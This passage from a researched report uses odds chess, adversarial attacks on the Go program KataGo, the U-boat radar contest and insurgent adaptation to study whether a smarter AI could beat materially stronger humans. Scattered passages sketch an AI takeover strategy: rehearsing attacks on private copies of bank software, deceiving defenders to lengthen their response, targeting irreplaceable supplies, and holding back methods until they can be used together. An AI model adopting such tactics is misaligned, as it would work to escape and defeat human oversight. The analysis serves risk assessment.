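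Suppose a losing engine has two moves. The first prolongs the game but leaves a win that 95% of opponents would find. The second loses at once to a reply that only 30% of opponents would find, and wins against everyone else. An engine designed to assume perfect play chooses the first and wins 5% of its games, although the second would win 70%. A contributor to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) describes a real choice of this kind. Black could give up a rook, which was "like resigning", or allow a checkmating combination that even a grandmaster might miss.

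Volunteers have adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to give odds. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume weaker replies. But Leela evaluates positions with a neural network, and ordinary networks had trouble when several pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when the bishops were gone, the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence".

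The volunteers then trained new networks on odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they used games between Leela, playing without a knight, and an engine that imitated strong human players. In an unofficial match at knight odds, the new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. The best earlier result for an engine against grandmasters at the same time limit was three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

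Even the improved engine played worse if it searched for too long. Leela explores possible continuations and spends more of its search on the replies that turn out best for its opponent. With enough searching, it finds the answer to each of its own traps and stops setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, avoids this by limiting how the program models its opponent. After examining the opponent's possible replies a small number of times, the program stops updating how likely it considers each one, but it keeps searching for its own best moves. The table shows how often each version, playing without its queen, beat a fixed opponent.

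| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the change was worth about 150 rating points.

Stockfish might have lost to titotal because it had never trained without a queen, or because it didn't try to exploit a weaker player. A later reviewer of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* looked for the answer in Leela's development and found no clear one. A contributor to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* recalls that the specially trained networks were much stronger than those using contempt alone, but their training dealt with both problems at once. Joshi's results are better evidence that expecting mistakes matters a great deal, because they come from changing how the engine searches.

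Titotal's nine wins out of ten are better evidence about Stockfish than about the value of a queen. By December 2025, a person needed to be close to international-master strength just to break even in blitz (games of a few minutes each) against Leela playing without its queen.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, against up to 12 people at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the organisers offered prize money for wins and draws, and that the conditions ruled out cheating.

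Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its performance rating was about 2321, which is the rating a player with a full set of pieces would need to score as well against them. The table compares this rating with Leela's blitz results against grandmasters in the world's top 50, also without a rook.

| Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Performance rating |
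|---|---|---|---|
| All rook-odds players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 9, 5, 3 | 2417 |
| Top-50 grandmasters | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, in most games | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |

The Jerusalem figures are probably a little low. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their official ratings. Leela also tends to allow an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and give Leela another chance to win.

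Players given an extra rook against the chess engine Leela needed almost perfect play to win. Every winner scored at least 97% on the chess site Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with those of another engine, Stockfish. Some players lost with 90 to 92%, and some who reached 94% drew. Leela complicated the position and gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error made the game close. High accuracy is partly a result of winning, though, because a player who has simplified the position has fewer ways to go wrong.

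Extra time helped the humans more than it does in ordinary chess. Leela's blitz and classical performance differed by about 600 points, compared with a usual estimate of around 500 for the difference in quality between the two speeds. Leela Chess Zero estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would break even in a classical game if Leela started without a rook. If Leela started without a knight instead, breaking even would take a rating of about 2600, that of a strong grandmaster. The required rating rises by a further 100 points if the pieces start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless.

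Even the very best players have struggled at blitz. Kaufman, who helps run the odds bots, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (lkaufman, 2025) that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura drew with Leela at queen odds in very fast games, lost 14–2 at knight odds and lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed players an extra second per move. They played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day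 but finished ahead, 20–14. He said his many games against the full queen-odds bot had helped. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

Skill still can't make up for every handicap. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 normal games of chess reports beating Leela on about the tenth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. This gave the player 39 points of material to Leela's 27. After enough trades, Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger.

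### How people learned to beat superhuman Go programs

Xiong improved by practising against the opponent he wanted to beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) automated this kind of practice in Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a program against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program played against a copy of KataGo that did not change, and learned only from its own side of the games.

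The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the stones. This attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Having KataGo search more positions lowered the attacker's win rate, but it was still 72% at ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

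The attacker played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the same strategy to beat several leading Go programs.

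This is the best evidence from games that people can beat a much more capable opponent by finding its blind spots, though they needed a machine to find this one. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding ring positions to its training. The original attack soon stopped working, but further training of the attacker made it work again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The other used a different type of neural network from the one in most Go programs. The table gives results from games in which the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.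 The 27% comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defended program | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known attacks | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 78% |

Each row involves a different attacker, so the figures don't show which defence was best. None of the defences stopped newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People can see that the variations are alike and easy to defend against, but the programs didn't learn the general idea. One attacker also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

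Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The alternation of attack and defense resembles the measure-countermeasure cycle in war, except that KataGo couldn't learn during a match. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updated itself while under attack might do better.

A company that kept a copy of a hostile AI could practise against it in the same way, without the AI's other copies finding out. The method would work less well if the AI changed after it escaped. An AI could also use the method against people. It could attack a copy of a bank's software thousands of times in private before trying the real one, but it would have no copy of an army or government to practise on.

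### Differences between games and war

Chess has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. In a war, a side can hide its forces, invent weapons or persuade enemy soldiers to defect, and titotal accepts that all of these options favour the more intelligent side. Thinking faster also helps less in chess than in war, because a chess player has to wait for the opponent to move.

Gaps in material can be far larger outside chess. An extra queen gives a player only 30% more points than the opponent, whereas an AI's robots might be outnumbered 100 to one. titotal points out that an AI discovered early could face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity. In the extreme case, a chess player with only a king cannot deliver checkmate, however well they play.

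People defending a world they already control would also be content with a draw. The rook-odds players in Jerusalem won only five games but avoided defeat in 13, or 42%. Even so, a defender would have only about a 7% chance of getting through three such games in a row undefeated. Chess players also get a full set of pieces back after every defeat. Xiong could learn from his losing first day because it did not weaken him in the next game, but a country that lost its army or power grid would have to fight on without it.

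## How long a technical lead lasted in the Second World War

In a war, people die from an opponent's new method while their side is working out what it is, so losses depend on how long that takes. The best-measured example is the Allied search for German submarines (U-boats) in the Bay of Biscay from 1942 to 1944. Both sides kept detailed records, and Allied scientists studied the results during the campaign.

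U-boats based in occupied France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, where they attacked merchant ships supplying Britain. They were slow underwater and ran on batteries, so they had to surface regularly to recharge with their diesel engines. British aircraft patrolled the Bay to catch them on the surface.

### Radar, receivers and a long misdiagnosis

By the end of 1941, U-boat crews had learned to surface only at night. British aircraft carried radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, but it lost contact with a submarine in the last mile of the approach. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh solved this by mounting a searchlight under the aircraft. He developed it outside official channels, and his superiors preferred a rival light until August 1941. According to *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990), aircraft with radar and the Leigh Light began night patrols in June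 1942.

The Germans responded quickly because they already understood this kind of radar and had taken a British set from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia that spring. They adapted a French radio receiver, the Metox, which picked up the radar's signals and gave a U-boat time to dive. The first boats carried it in September, and most had it by December. *Offensive Search*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's (1946) report on the American analysis of the submarine war, gives monthly averages for this period and the following months.

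| Period | Flying hours | U-boat crossings | Sightings | Sightings per 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 1942: metre-wave radar and Leigh Light | 3,400 | 71 | 30 | 43 |
| October 1942–January 1943: Metox in use | 3,800 | 117 | 15 | 13 |
| February–July 1943: centimetric radar arrives | 5,500 | 101 | 61 | 60 |

Metox may not fully explain the fall in sightings. In *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, another chapter of the report, Sternhell and Thorndike note that winter weather made flying harder, and that aircraft near Trinidad found little sign of effective German receivers in the same months. They suggest that the Leigh Light had frightened some U-boat crews into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and that Metox gave them the confidence to surface at night again.

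In February and March 1943, British aircraft began using radar with a wavelength of ten centimetres, which Metox couldn't detect. *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, includes a U-boat captain's message of 7 March: "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless." The captain was right, but German experts spent the next six months pursuing other explanations.

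German experts first supposed that the radar's signals had become inaudible in the operator's headphones, so they added a visual indicator to the receiver. By chance, Allied naval aircraft in the Mediterranean were then using inaudible signals, so the indicator worked there, and for a couple of months the experts seem to have believed they had solved the problem. They next suspected that the aircraft were using infra-red detectors, because crews had reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft. They covered U-boats with a special paint, which, according to McCue, made the boats easier to detect by radar.

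In August the Germans decided that the Metox receiver was giving the boats away. It emitted radio waves, and tests showed that an aircraft could pick them up 30 miles away. A British prisoner encouraged the idea by falsely claiming that aircraft homed in on Metox from enormous distances. Karl Dönitz, the admiral who commanded the U-boats, ordered them to switch it off. The Allies had looked into homing on the receiver but given up because it was impractical. The ban left U-boats with less protection against any aircraft that still carried the older radar.

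The German air force had held the real explanation for the navy's submarine losses since March, when it recovered a ten-centimetre radar set from a British bomber that came down at Rotterdam. The navy didn't connect the set with those losses until September. Some British officials had predicted that the Germans would eventually capture a set if bombers carried it over enemy territory. They wanted to keep the new radar for anti-submarine patrols but were overruled.

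The response lag for centimetric radar had the four parts described earlier. Noticing took about a month and diagnosing about six. The Germans developed and fielded a new receiver, Naxos, in only about another month, but the first version had a short range and broke easily. The U-boat's crew had to put up the antenna each time the boat surfaced and take it down before diving. The OP-20-G history reports that one captain was lost at sea after trouble with the antenna during a crash dive. The same history says a better antenna made Naxos effective in February 1944, while Sternhell and Thorndike date the first really effective receivers to April. The whole lag was eight months to the first usable receiver, or 12 to 14 months to a good one.

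The Allies then overestimated Naxos. After hearing about it in December 1943, several squadrons switched off their radar. Sternhell and Thorndike calculate that night patrols over the Bay should have made 149 contacts between October and January if nothing had changed. Crews saw 46 U-boats, and another 65 probable U-boats vanished from the radar before anyone saw them. Even if Naxos caused the entire shortfall, it reduced sightings by only 69%. Under most conditions, crews could still search several times as much sea with radar as by eye, so switching it off lost them more sightings than Naxos could have.

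Early in 1944 the Germans introduced the snorkel, a tube that supplied air to a U-boat's diesel engines while the boat stayed just below the surface. At night, aircraft looking for snorkels could effectively search a strip of sea only a tenth of a mile wide, about 1% of the width they could search for surfaced boats. *Schnorchel U-Boats Operate in British Home Waters*, another chapter of the report, describes U-boats working close to the British coast in relative safety from aircraft. But the U-boats were slow and had to hunt in confined waters, where surface ships had a good chance of finding them.

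### How McCue measured each side's lead

A month with many sightings might mean that the radar was good, that more aircraft were flying, or that the Bay was full of U-boats. Wartime analysts separated these possibilities with the operational sweep rate:

sweep rate = sightings ÷ (flying hours × U-boats per square mile)

A sweep rate of 200 square miles an hour means that an aircraft found as many U-boats as a perfect searcher would find by examining that area every hour. McCue recalculated the rate using the number of U-boats recorded in Dönitz's war diary, because the Allies had underestimated how long boats took to cross. The last column below follows from those figures and the search area of 130,000 square miles.

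| Month | Sightings | Flying hours | Average number of U-boats in the Bay | Sweep rate (square miles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 26 | 2,600 | 5.23 | 249 |
| December 1942 | 14 | 3,400 | 9.06 | 59 |
| May 1943 | 98 | 5,350 | 11.35 | 210 |
| August 1943 | 7 | 7,000 | 5.52 | 24 |

The rises and falls in the sweep rate still matched the introduction of new equipment and tactics after McCue adjusted for the seasons in two separate ways. The seasons could otherwise have explained much of this pattern, because British radars arrived in spring and early summer, as the days lengthened, and German countermeasures tended to arrive in autumn. McCue used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves, to remove the wave that repeats every 12 months. He also estimated how the sweep rate varied with hours of daylight, which explained only 14% of the variation. The Fourier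 method probably understates the effect of new equipment and tactics, because it removes anything that happened to follow a yearly rhythm.

McCue then compared each month's adjusted sweep rate with the rates in later months to see how long a good or bad spell lasted. Rates up to four months apart tended to be high or low together, but rates further apart showed no such relationship. He infers that a new device or tactic radically changed the contest about every five months. The evidence is thin, since he had only 24 monthly figures and the correlations narrowly failed the usual test of statistical significance.

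He also estimated the average effect of a single innovation, treating all innovations as equal in size. British innovations raised the sweep rate immediately and German ones lowered it. Both effects disappeared within one to two months, and the rate then rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts. Countermeasures could cause this reversal, but so could overconfidence or crews gradually ceasing to follow new orders. Overall, the swings favoured the British.

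Sightings in the table stayed high for four months after the first radar and six months after the second, much longer than the one to two months in the average British response. That average covers only those two radars, and new sets reached the squadrons gradually, so its exact shape doesn't mean much. Four to six months is probably a better estimate of how long each British lead lasted.

### An answer that needed no diagnosis

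The most effective German response to the patrols was to keep U-boats underwater as much as possible, which Dönitz first ordered in July 1942, before Metox was ready. In April 1943 he instead told them to surface by day and fight back with anti-aircraft guns, and he later told them to cross in groups. Aircraft then flew close enough together to call one another in, and in July they sank 13 U-boats in the Bay. By August the U-boats were again staying underwater as much as possible, and the sweep rate fell to about a ninth of its May level.

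Staying underwater hid U-boats however the aircraft were searching for them, even if the German experts were wrong about inaudible signals, infra-red and Metox. McCue finds that the order to stay submerged kept its effect better than the average German innovation. Dönitz had never withdrawn the 1942 order, so the need to repeat it in 1943 suggests that crews had gradually stopped following it.

Sternhell and Thorndike calculate how travelling mostly submerged affected a U-boat's crossing of a 300-mile band of patrolled sea. A boat that stayed on the surface at ten knots took 30 hours and was exposed throughout. One that surfaced for only a tenth of the time took 125 hours and was exposed for 13. This more than halved its exposure but added about four days to the crossing, during which it couldn't attack merchant ships.

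McCue simulated the whole campaign to find out whether this was worthwhile. Each month, the simulation moved U-boats between the ports, the Bay and the Atlantic, and counted the merchant ships they sank. When the simulated boats always crossed the Bay on the surface, more of them were lost, but they sank 115 more merchant ships over the two years. Staying submerged as much as possible was therefore the best defence against aircraft, but it weakened the U-boat campaign. The air patrols helped the Allies even in months when they sank no U-boats, because the U-boats wasted time hiding from them.

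An AI's opponents could face a similar choice. People who suspected an AI had broken into their networks could disconnect them without knowing how it got in. But if they had to keep hospitals, banks and power stations offline for months, the AI might gain more from their precautions than from the original attack.

### Repairs, refuelling and codebreaking

The simulation also shows how much the electronic contest mattered compared with other factors. Under historical conditions, it gives about 1,700 merchant ships sunk between January 1942 and January 1944, close to the actual 1,650. McCue then changed one condition at a time.

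| Change | Effect on merchant ships sunk |
|---|---|
| No submarine tankers to refuel U-boats at sea | −484 |
| Twice as many submarine tankers | +347 |
| Twice the repair capacity in French ports | +156 |
| No air patrols over the Bay, so U-boats cross on the surface | +145 |
| Naxos enters service six months earlier | +7 |

If the German air force had told the navy about the captured radar at once, U-boats would have sunk only about seven more ships, because the French ports had too few skilled workers to repair the boats. A boat that survived the trip home joined a growing queue, and some never went to sea again. This illustrates Amodei's point about marginal returns, since a better receiver added little when repairs were in short supply.

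A submarine tanker could keep about ten boats at sea for an extra month. Each refuelling saved a boat two trips through the Bay of Biscay and delayed its wait for repairs. The Allies found many of these tankers by reading German Enigma messages. *Aircraft Defeat U-Boats Attempted Come-Back and Force Adoption of Maximum Submergence*, part of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, describes the Allies' best day of July 1943, when aircraft and ships sank a group of three U-boats, two of them supply boats. After these and other losses, boats in distant waters had to go home about two weeks early.

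McCue's simulation holds everything else constant, but a real enemy would adapt. The Allies might have found ways to sink more tankers if Germany had built more, although McCue notes that codebreaking already had top priority. Historians also disagree about how much the decrypted messages contributed to individual sinkings. Even so, the differences in the table are large enough to suggest that supply and repair mattered more than receivers. A cognitive advantage may therefore do the most damage when it is used to find the few things an opponent can't easily replace, and the same applies to people trying to stop an AI.

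### German beams and British foil

In 1940 and 1941, the British had to respond to German bombing beams. German bombers found their targets at night with a system called Knickebein. The pilot flew along one radio beam and dropped the bombs where a second beam crossed it, accurate to within about a square mile. *The Blitz*, a chapter of an official history of the Royal Air Force, describes how the physicist R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, worked out from captured crews and other evidence that the beams existed.

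A leading expert on radio waves nearly got the search cancelled by objecting that waves this short couldn't bend far enough around the Earth to reach England from Germany. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, insisted on a test, and on 21 June 1940 an aircraft found a beam less than half a mile wide that ran over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines. British engineers turned hospital equipment into crude jammers and adapted radio beacons to retransmit the signal, making the beam too wide to be useful. These countermeasures were ready when the main night offensive began in September, so the effective lag was zero.

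The X-Gerät, a more precise system that a specialist German unit began using over Britain in August 1940, took longer to defeat. The British had jammers in place by November but had measured the pitch of the German signal wrongly. The jammers transmitted a note of 1,500 cycles per second, while filters in the German receivers let through only notes close to 2,000, so the jamming did almost nothing during the devastating raid on Coventry on 14 November. The British corrected the error after examining a receiver from a bomber that had come down on the Dorset coast earlier that month. The lag was about three to four months, and the measurement error accounted for the last part of it. When the Germans began using a third system, the Y-Gerät, on a large scale in early 1941, the British were ready to jam it.

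The British and German experts both made serious mistakes. The British responded faster largely because someone tested the disputed theory within days, and because Jones's office brought together evidence from prisoners, wreckage and radio signals. The Germans had the evidence about centimetric radar too, but it was in the wrong branch of the armed forces. Countering the beams made the German bombers less accurate but didn't stop the bombing. This was of limited help to London, which was too large to miss, and between 150 and 300 bombers attacked it on most nights from early September to mid-November.

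Britain also delayed using Window, now usually called chaff. Aircraft dropped bundles of metal foil strips to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. It worked in tests in 1942, but commanders held it back because the Germans could copy it as soon as they picked up a strip, and British radar was vulnerable too. Germany had independently invented the same thing and was holding it back for the same reason. The British first used Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, when German bombers had become a much smaller threat. They lost 12 of 791 aircraft, far fewer than usual. Within weeks, German fighters were finding bombers by eye over the burning cities, and by winter many had a new radar that the foil affected much less.

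By holding Window back, the British lost more than a year of its benefits but delayed the start of the German response. Whether an AI would make the same choice depends on what it had to lose. If it relied on computers that were vulnerable to the same attack, it might keep its best methods secret until it could use them all at once.

### Gain, delay and the time needed to win

The physicist Herbert York called the belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage "the fallacy of the last move". McCue thinks that people who have learned to avoid this mistake often make another, which he calls "the fallacy of the second-to-last move", when they conclude that an innovation isn't worth making because the enemy will eventually counter it. In the Bay, the Germans countered both British radars, but the patrols were still worthwhile. McCue calculates that the patrols used about 78,000 hours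 of work for each U-boat they sank, while building a U-boat took between 250,000 and 800,000.

York's fallacy is a danger for people who think a single brilliant invention would give an AI control of the world. McCue's is a danger for people who answer every takeover scenario by saying that humanity would adapt. A simple model shows what each of them leaves out:

total gain = gain per month × response lag in months

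These figures from the Bay are only an illustration. From October 1942 to January 1943, aircraft made 15 sightings a month. After allowing for changes in flying hours and U-boat crossings, aircraft with the old equipment would have made about 19 a month from February to July 1943. They actually made 61, a gain of about 42 a month. About 7% of sightings in those months ended in a sinking, so the gain was roughly three U-boats a month, or 18 over the six months before the boats went back to maximum submergence. If Dönitz had given that order after three months, the total would have been nine, and if he had waited a year, 36. These estimates include the effects of better weather and of the disastrous order to fight on the surface, so the true gain from radar was probably smaller.

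The model must also include the time an attacker takes to win. If that is shorter than the response lag, the countermeasure comes too late to matter. Sternhell and Thorndike work through an imaginary campaign in which the enemy starts with 100 submarines, builds five a month and loses five a month to surface ships. Aircraft then begin to sight every submarine in transit and sink one in ten of those they sight, which at first doubles the losses. By their equations, the fleet shrinks slowly towards 50, with about 77 submarines left after six months and 60 after 16 months.

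Suppose the enemy has to give up when only 60 submarines are left. A countermeasure that takes six months will then save the fleet. But if the aircraft sink four in ten of the submarines they sight, the fleet falls to 60 in less than three months, and the same countermeasure comes too late. The length of a response lag therefore means little without the rate of losses, and attacks that could finish before anyone responds need separate treatment.

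The multiplication leaves out the losses that remain after the countermeasure arrives. In the imaginary campaign, a fleet that had fallen to 77 would need about 14 months to make up half its losses, even if aircraft never sank another submarine. Six months of advantage would therefore weaken the enemy for years, and a second innovation during that time would strike a smaller fleet. The Incas likewise learned to beat Spanish cavalry after they had lost their capital and their emperor.

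A cognitive lead could change every number in the model. Better designs would increase the monthly gain, and better deception would lengthen the lag before countermeasures, as the British prisoner's story about Metox may have done. Faster invention would shorten the wait for the next advantage. The British hunted U-boats successfully in ten of the 14 months from June 1942 to July 1943. If centimetric radar had arrived in October 1942 instead of February 1943, they might have avoided the four-month gap.

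Defenders can shorten the lag too, and in more recent wars both sides have gone through the cycle much faster. The Germans were already responding faster by January 1944, when they recovered a three-centimetre radar from a bomber lost over Berlin. This time they assumed that aircraft hunting U-boats would soon carry it, and began work on a warning receiver before the Allies had achieved much with the radar at sea. They started fitting the receiver to U-boats in late spring.

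## Adaptation in Iraq and Ukraine

Unlike the states that fought over the Bay of Biscay, the insurgents who fought American-led forces in Iraq after 2003 had no large industry or professional scientists. Their deadliest weapon was the roadside bomb, which was cheap and easy to modify. Ukraine has factories and wealthy allies, but fewer soldiers and conventional weapons than Russia. The two wars provide evidence of how far quick adaptation can make up for a shortage of resources.

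### Roadside bombs in Iraq

The American campaign against roadside bombs began in 2003 with an Army task force of 12 people. By 2008 it had become an agency with 3,100 staff and a budget of more than $4 billion a year, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008). The agency and its predecessors had by then spent nearly $14 billion, including more than $2.3 billion on jamming the signals of cheap triggers such as garage-door openers. *Counter-Improvised Explosive Devices* (2012), from GAO, Congress's audit office, reports a further $40 billion for armoured vehicles from other budgets. GAO found 1,340 projects across 45 organisations, and the Pentagon had no complete list of them.

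Officials defended the spending by pointing out that insurgents needed more and more bombs to cause one casualty. The figures below come from an agency official quoted in Danger Room's *"IED Defeat" Group* (2007) and from *Attrition* (2011), published by the military news site StrategyPage.

| Date | Bombs per coalition casualty in Iraq | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the war | About 1 | Danger Room |
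| 2006 | About 5 | StrategyPage |
| Mid-2007 | About 6 | Danger Room |
| 2008 | 9 | StrategyPage |

This ratio is a poor measure of success. If insurgents plant six times as many bombs and each is a sixth as likely to hurt anyone, the number of casualties stays the same. Something like this happened in the early years. The agency's director says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US losses in Iraq spike from IED attacks* (May 2007) that casualties had stayed about level since January 2004 while the number of bombs had risen steadily. The countermeasures made each bomb less dangerous, but the insurgents made up for it by planting more.

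CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* reports that bombs wounded an average of about 336 American soldiers a month in Iraq from 2004 to 2008, but about 25 a month in the first nine months of 2010. The House committee warns against crediting the agency with the decline. All kinds of violence fell in Iraq after the Americans changed their strategy, Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda and the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr declared a ceasefire. American combat troops were also leaving by 2010. The agency's next director told the military news service DVIDS that troops found and cleared about half the bombs before they did damage, and that tips from local people were especially helpful. The insurgents could change their bombs but could not quickly stop local people from reporting where they were.

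In Afghanistan, insurgents kept pace with countermeasures for longer. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) analysed declassified records of 94,679 bombs and caches of bomb material from 2006 to 2014. About 39% of the recorded cases ended in an explosion. Neither that share nor the chance that an explosion harmed coalition forces fell over the nine years, although the US was spending about $4 billion a year on countermeasures. Attacks on Afghan police and army units, which mostly kept their old equipment, became more effective. This suggests the coalition's spending stopped its losses from getting worse, but Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

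### The Red Queen's learning curve

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The physicist Neil Johnson used this idea to model insurgencies. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Pattern in escalations in insurgent and terrorist activity*, published in *Science*, looked at the time between "fatal days", on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. Their preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, gives the formula:

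τₙ = τ₁ × *n*^(−*b*)

Here τ₁ is the gap between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the *n*th gap, and *b* measures how quickly the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the hundredth is 10.

Johnson and colleagues explain the formula by imagining that the insurgents have a lead, *R*, over the army. Each round of adaptation raises or lowers *R* by one at random, like a coin toss. After *n* tosses the average of *R*² is *n*, because each toss adds one to it and the products of different tosses average out to zero. The typical size of *R* is therefore √*n*. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to *R*, the gap between them shrinks as 1/√*n*, so *b* is 0.5. If the army cancelled every advance at once, *R* and *b* would both stay near zero. If the army never responded, *R* would grow by one each round and *b* would be 1. The values of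 *b* for the real provinces were scattered widely around 0.5.

They also found that provinces with a longer first gap usually had a higher *b*, and used this to predict later fatal days from the first two. Some of the pattern may come from the fitting, since a line through noisy points tends to fall more steeply if it starts too high. The blog post *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my* criticizes the *Science* paper for barely testing its predictions on data held back from the fit. The preprint does make predictions for three Afghan provinces from a line fitted to the others, and describes the agreement as surprisingly good.

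Political scientists criticized the study's data and model. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) points out that the study counts about 1,200 fatal bombings in Iraq, while insurgents planted about 86,000 bombs there. It also argues that the model omits civilians, whose support both sides were competing for, and that the study doesn't properly test other explanations.

Attacks can also become more frequent because a group grows. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied nearly 400 groups and found that they attacked more often as they gained experience, but that their attacks didn't become deadlier. In their model, each attack brings in recruits, who form new cells that plan further attacks in parallel. The gap between attacks then shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of attacks so far, even if nobody learns anything.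 A shrinking gap is therefore weak evidence of learning.

The insurgents' learning and growth were not bound to continue. In Iraq's provinces, the gaps between attacks began to lengthen around when the US sent extra troops in 2007. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* also reports that insurgents pulled ahead more slowly with roadside bombs than with other attacks, which Johnson's team took as a sign that the coalition adapted better to bombs. This is some evidence that the billions spent on countering roadside bombs helped.

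### Drones, jammers and cable

Two studies based on interviews cover most of the drone war in Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), written for the French think tank Ifri, covers 2022 to 2025. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written by Molloy for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, engineers and officials and continues to June 2026.

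In spring 2022, Ukrainian soldiers used shop-bought drones to spot Russian columns up to ten kilometres away. Russia brought in truck-mounted jammers, which drowned out the radio signals between drone and pilot. By autumn the Ukrainians had added amplifiers and remote antennas, which brought the range back to slightly more than it had been before the jamming. In early 2023 small drones came to be used for attack as well as reconnaissance, as pilots wearing video goggles began to steer "first-person view" (FPV) drones into their targets. During 2023 jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms, so small units could have their own.

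Pilots responded to jamming by changing frequency. According to Molloy, FPV drones mainly used two radio bands in 2023, but by 2025 they were spread between 300 and 1,200 megahertz. This favoured attackers, who needed only one clear frequency, while defenders had to jam them all. Success in these early rounds depended on operators noticing which drones were failing and telling the people who built them, rather than on a new physical principle or a large factory.

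Radio jamming does not work on drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a hair-thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries its video and commands. One of Molloy's interviewees says his company built such a drone in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented a Russian one in use. Ukrainians copied it within a week, but Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine struggled to make it in quantity, while Russia began raising production that November. Ukraine had the idea first and could quickly copy the Russian version, so Russia's advantage came from production.

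The cable also made drones heavier and slower, and it caught on trees. Soldiers in wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region shot the drones down with shotguns, and both armies turned to physical defences. These were simpler than jammers, but they worked however the pilot controlled the drone, much as staying underwater protected U-boats from every kind of radar.

### What onboard AI has changed

AI guidance is another way to counter jamming. A pilot picks a target, and onboard software steers the drone towards it even if the radio link fails. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, gives the example of the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance system.

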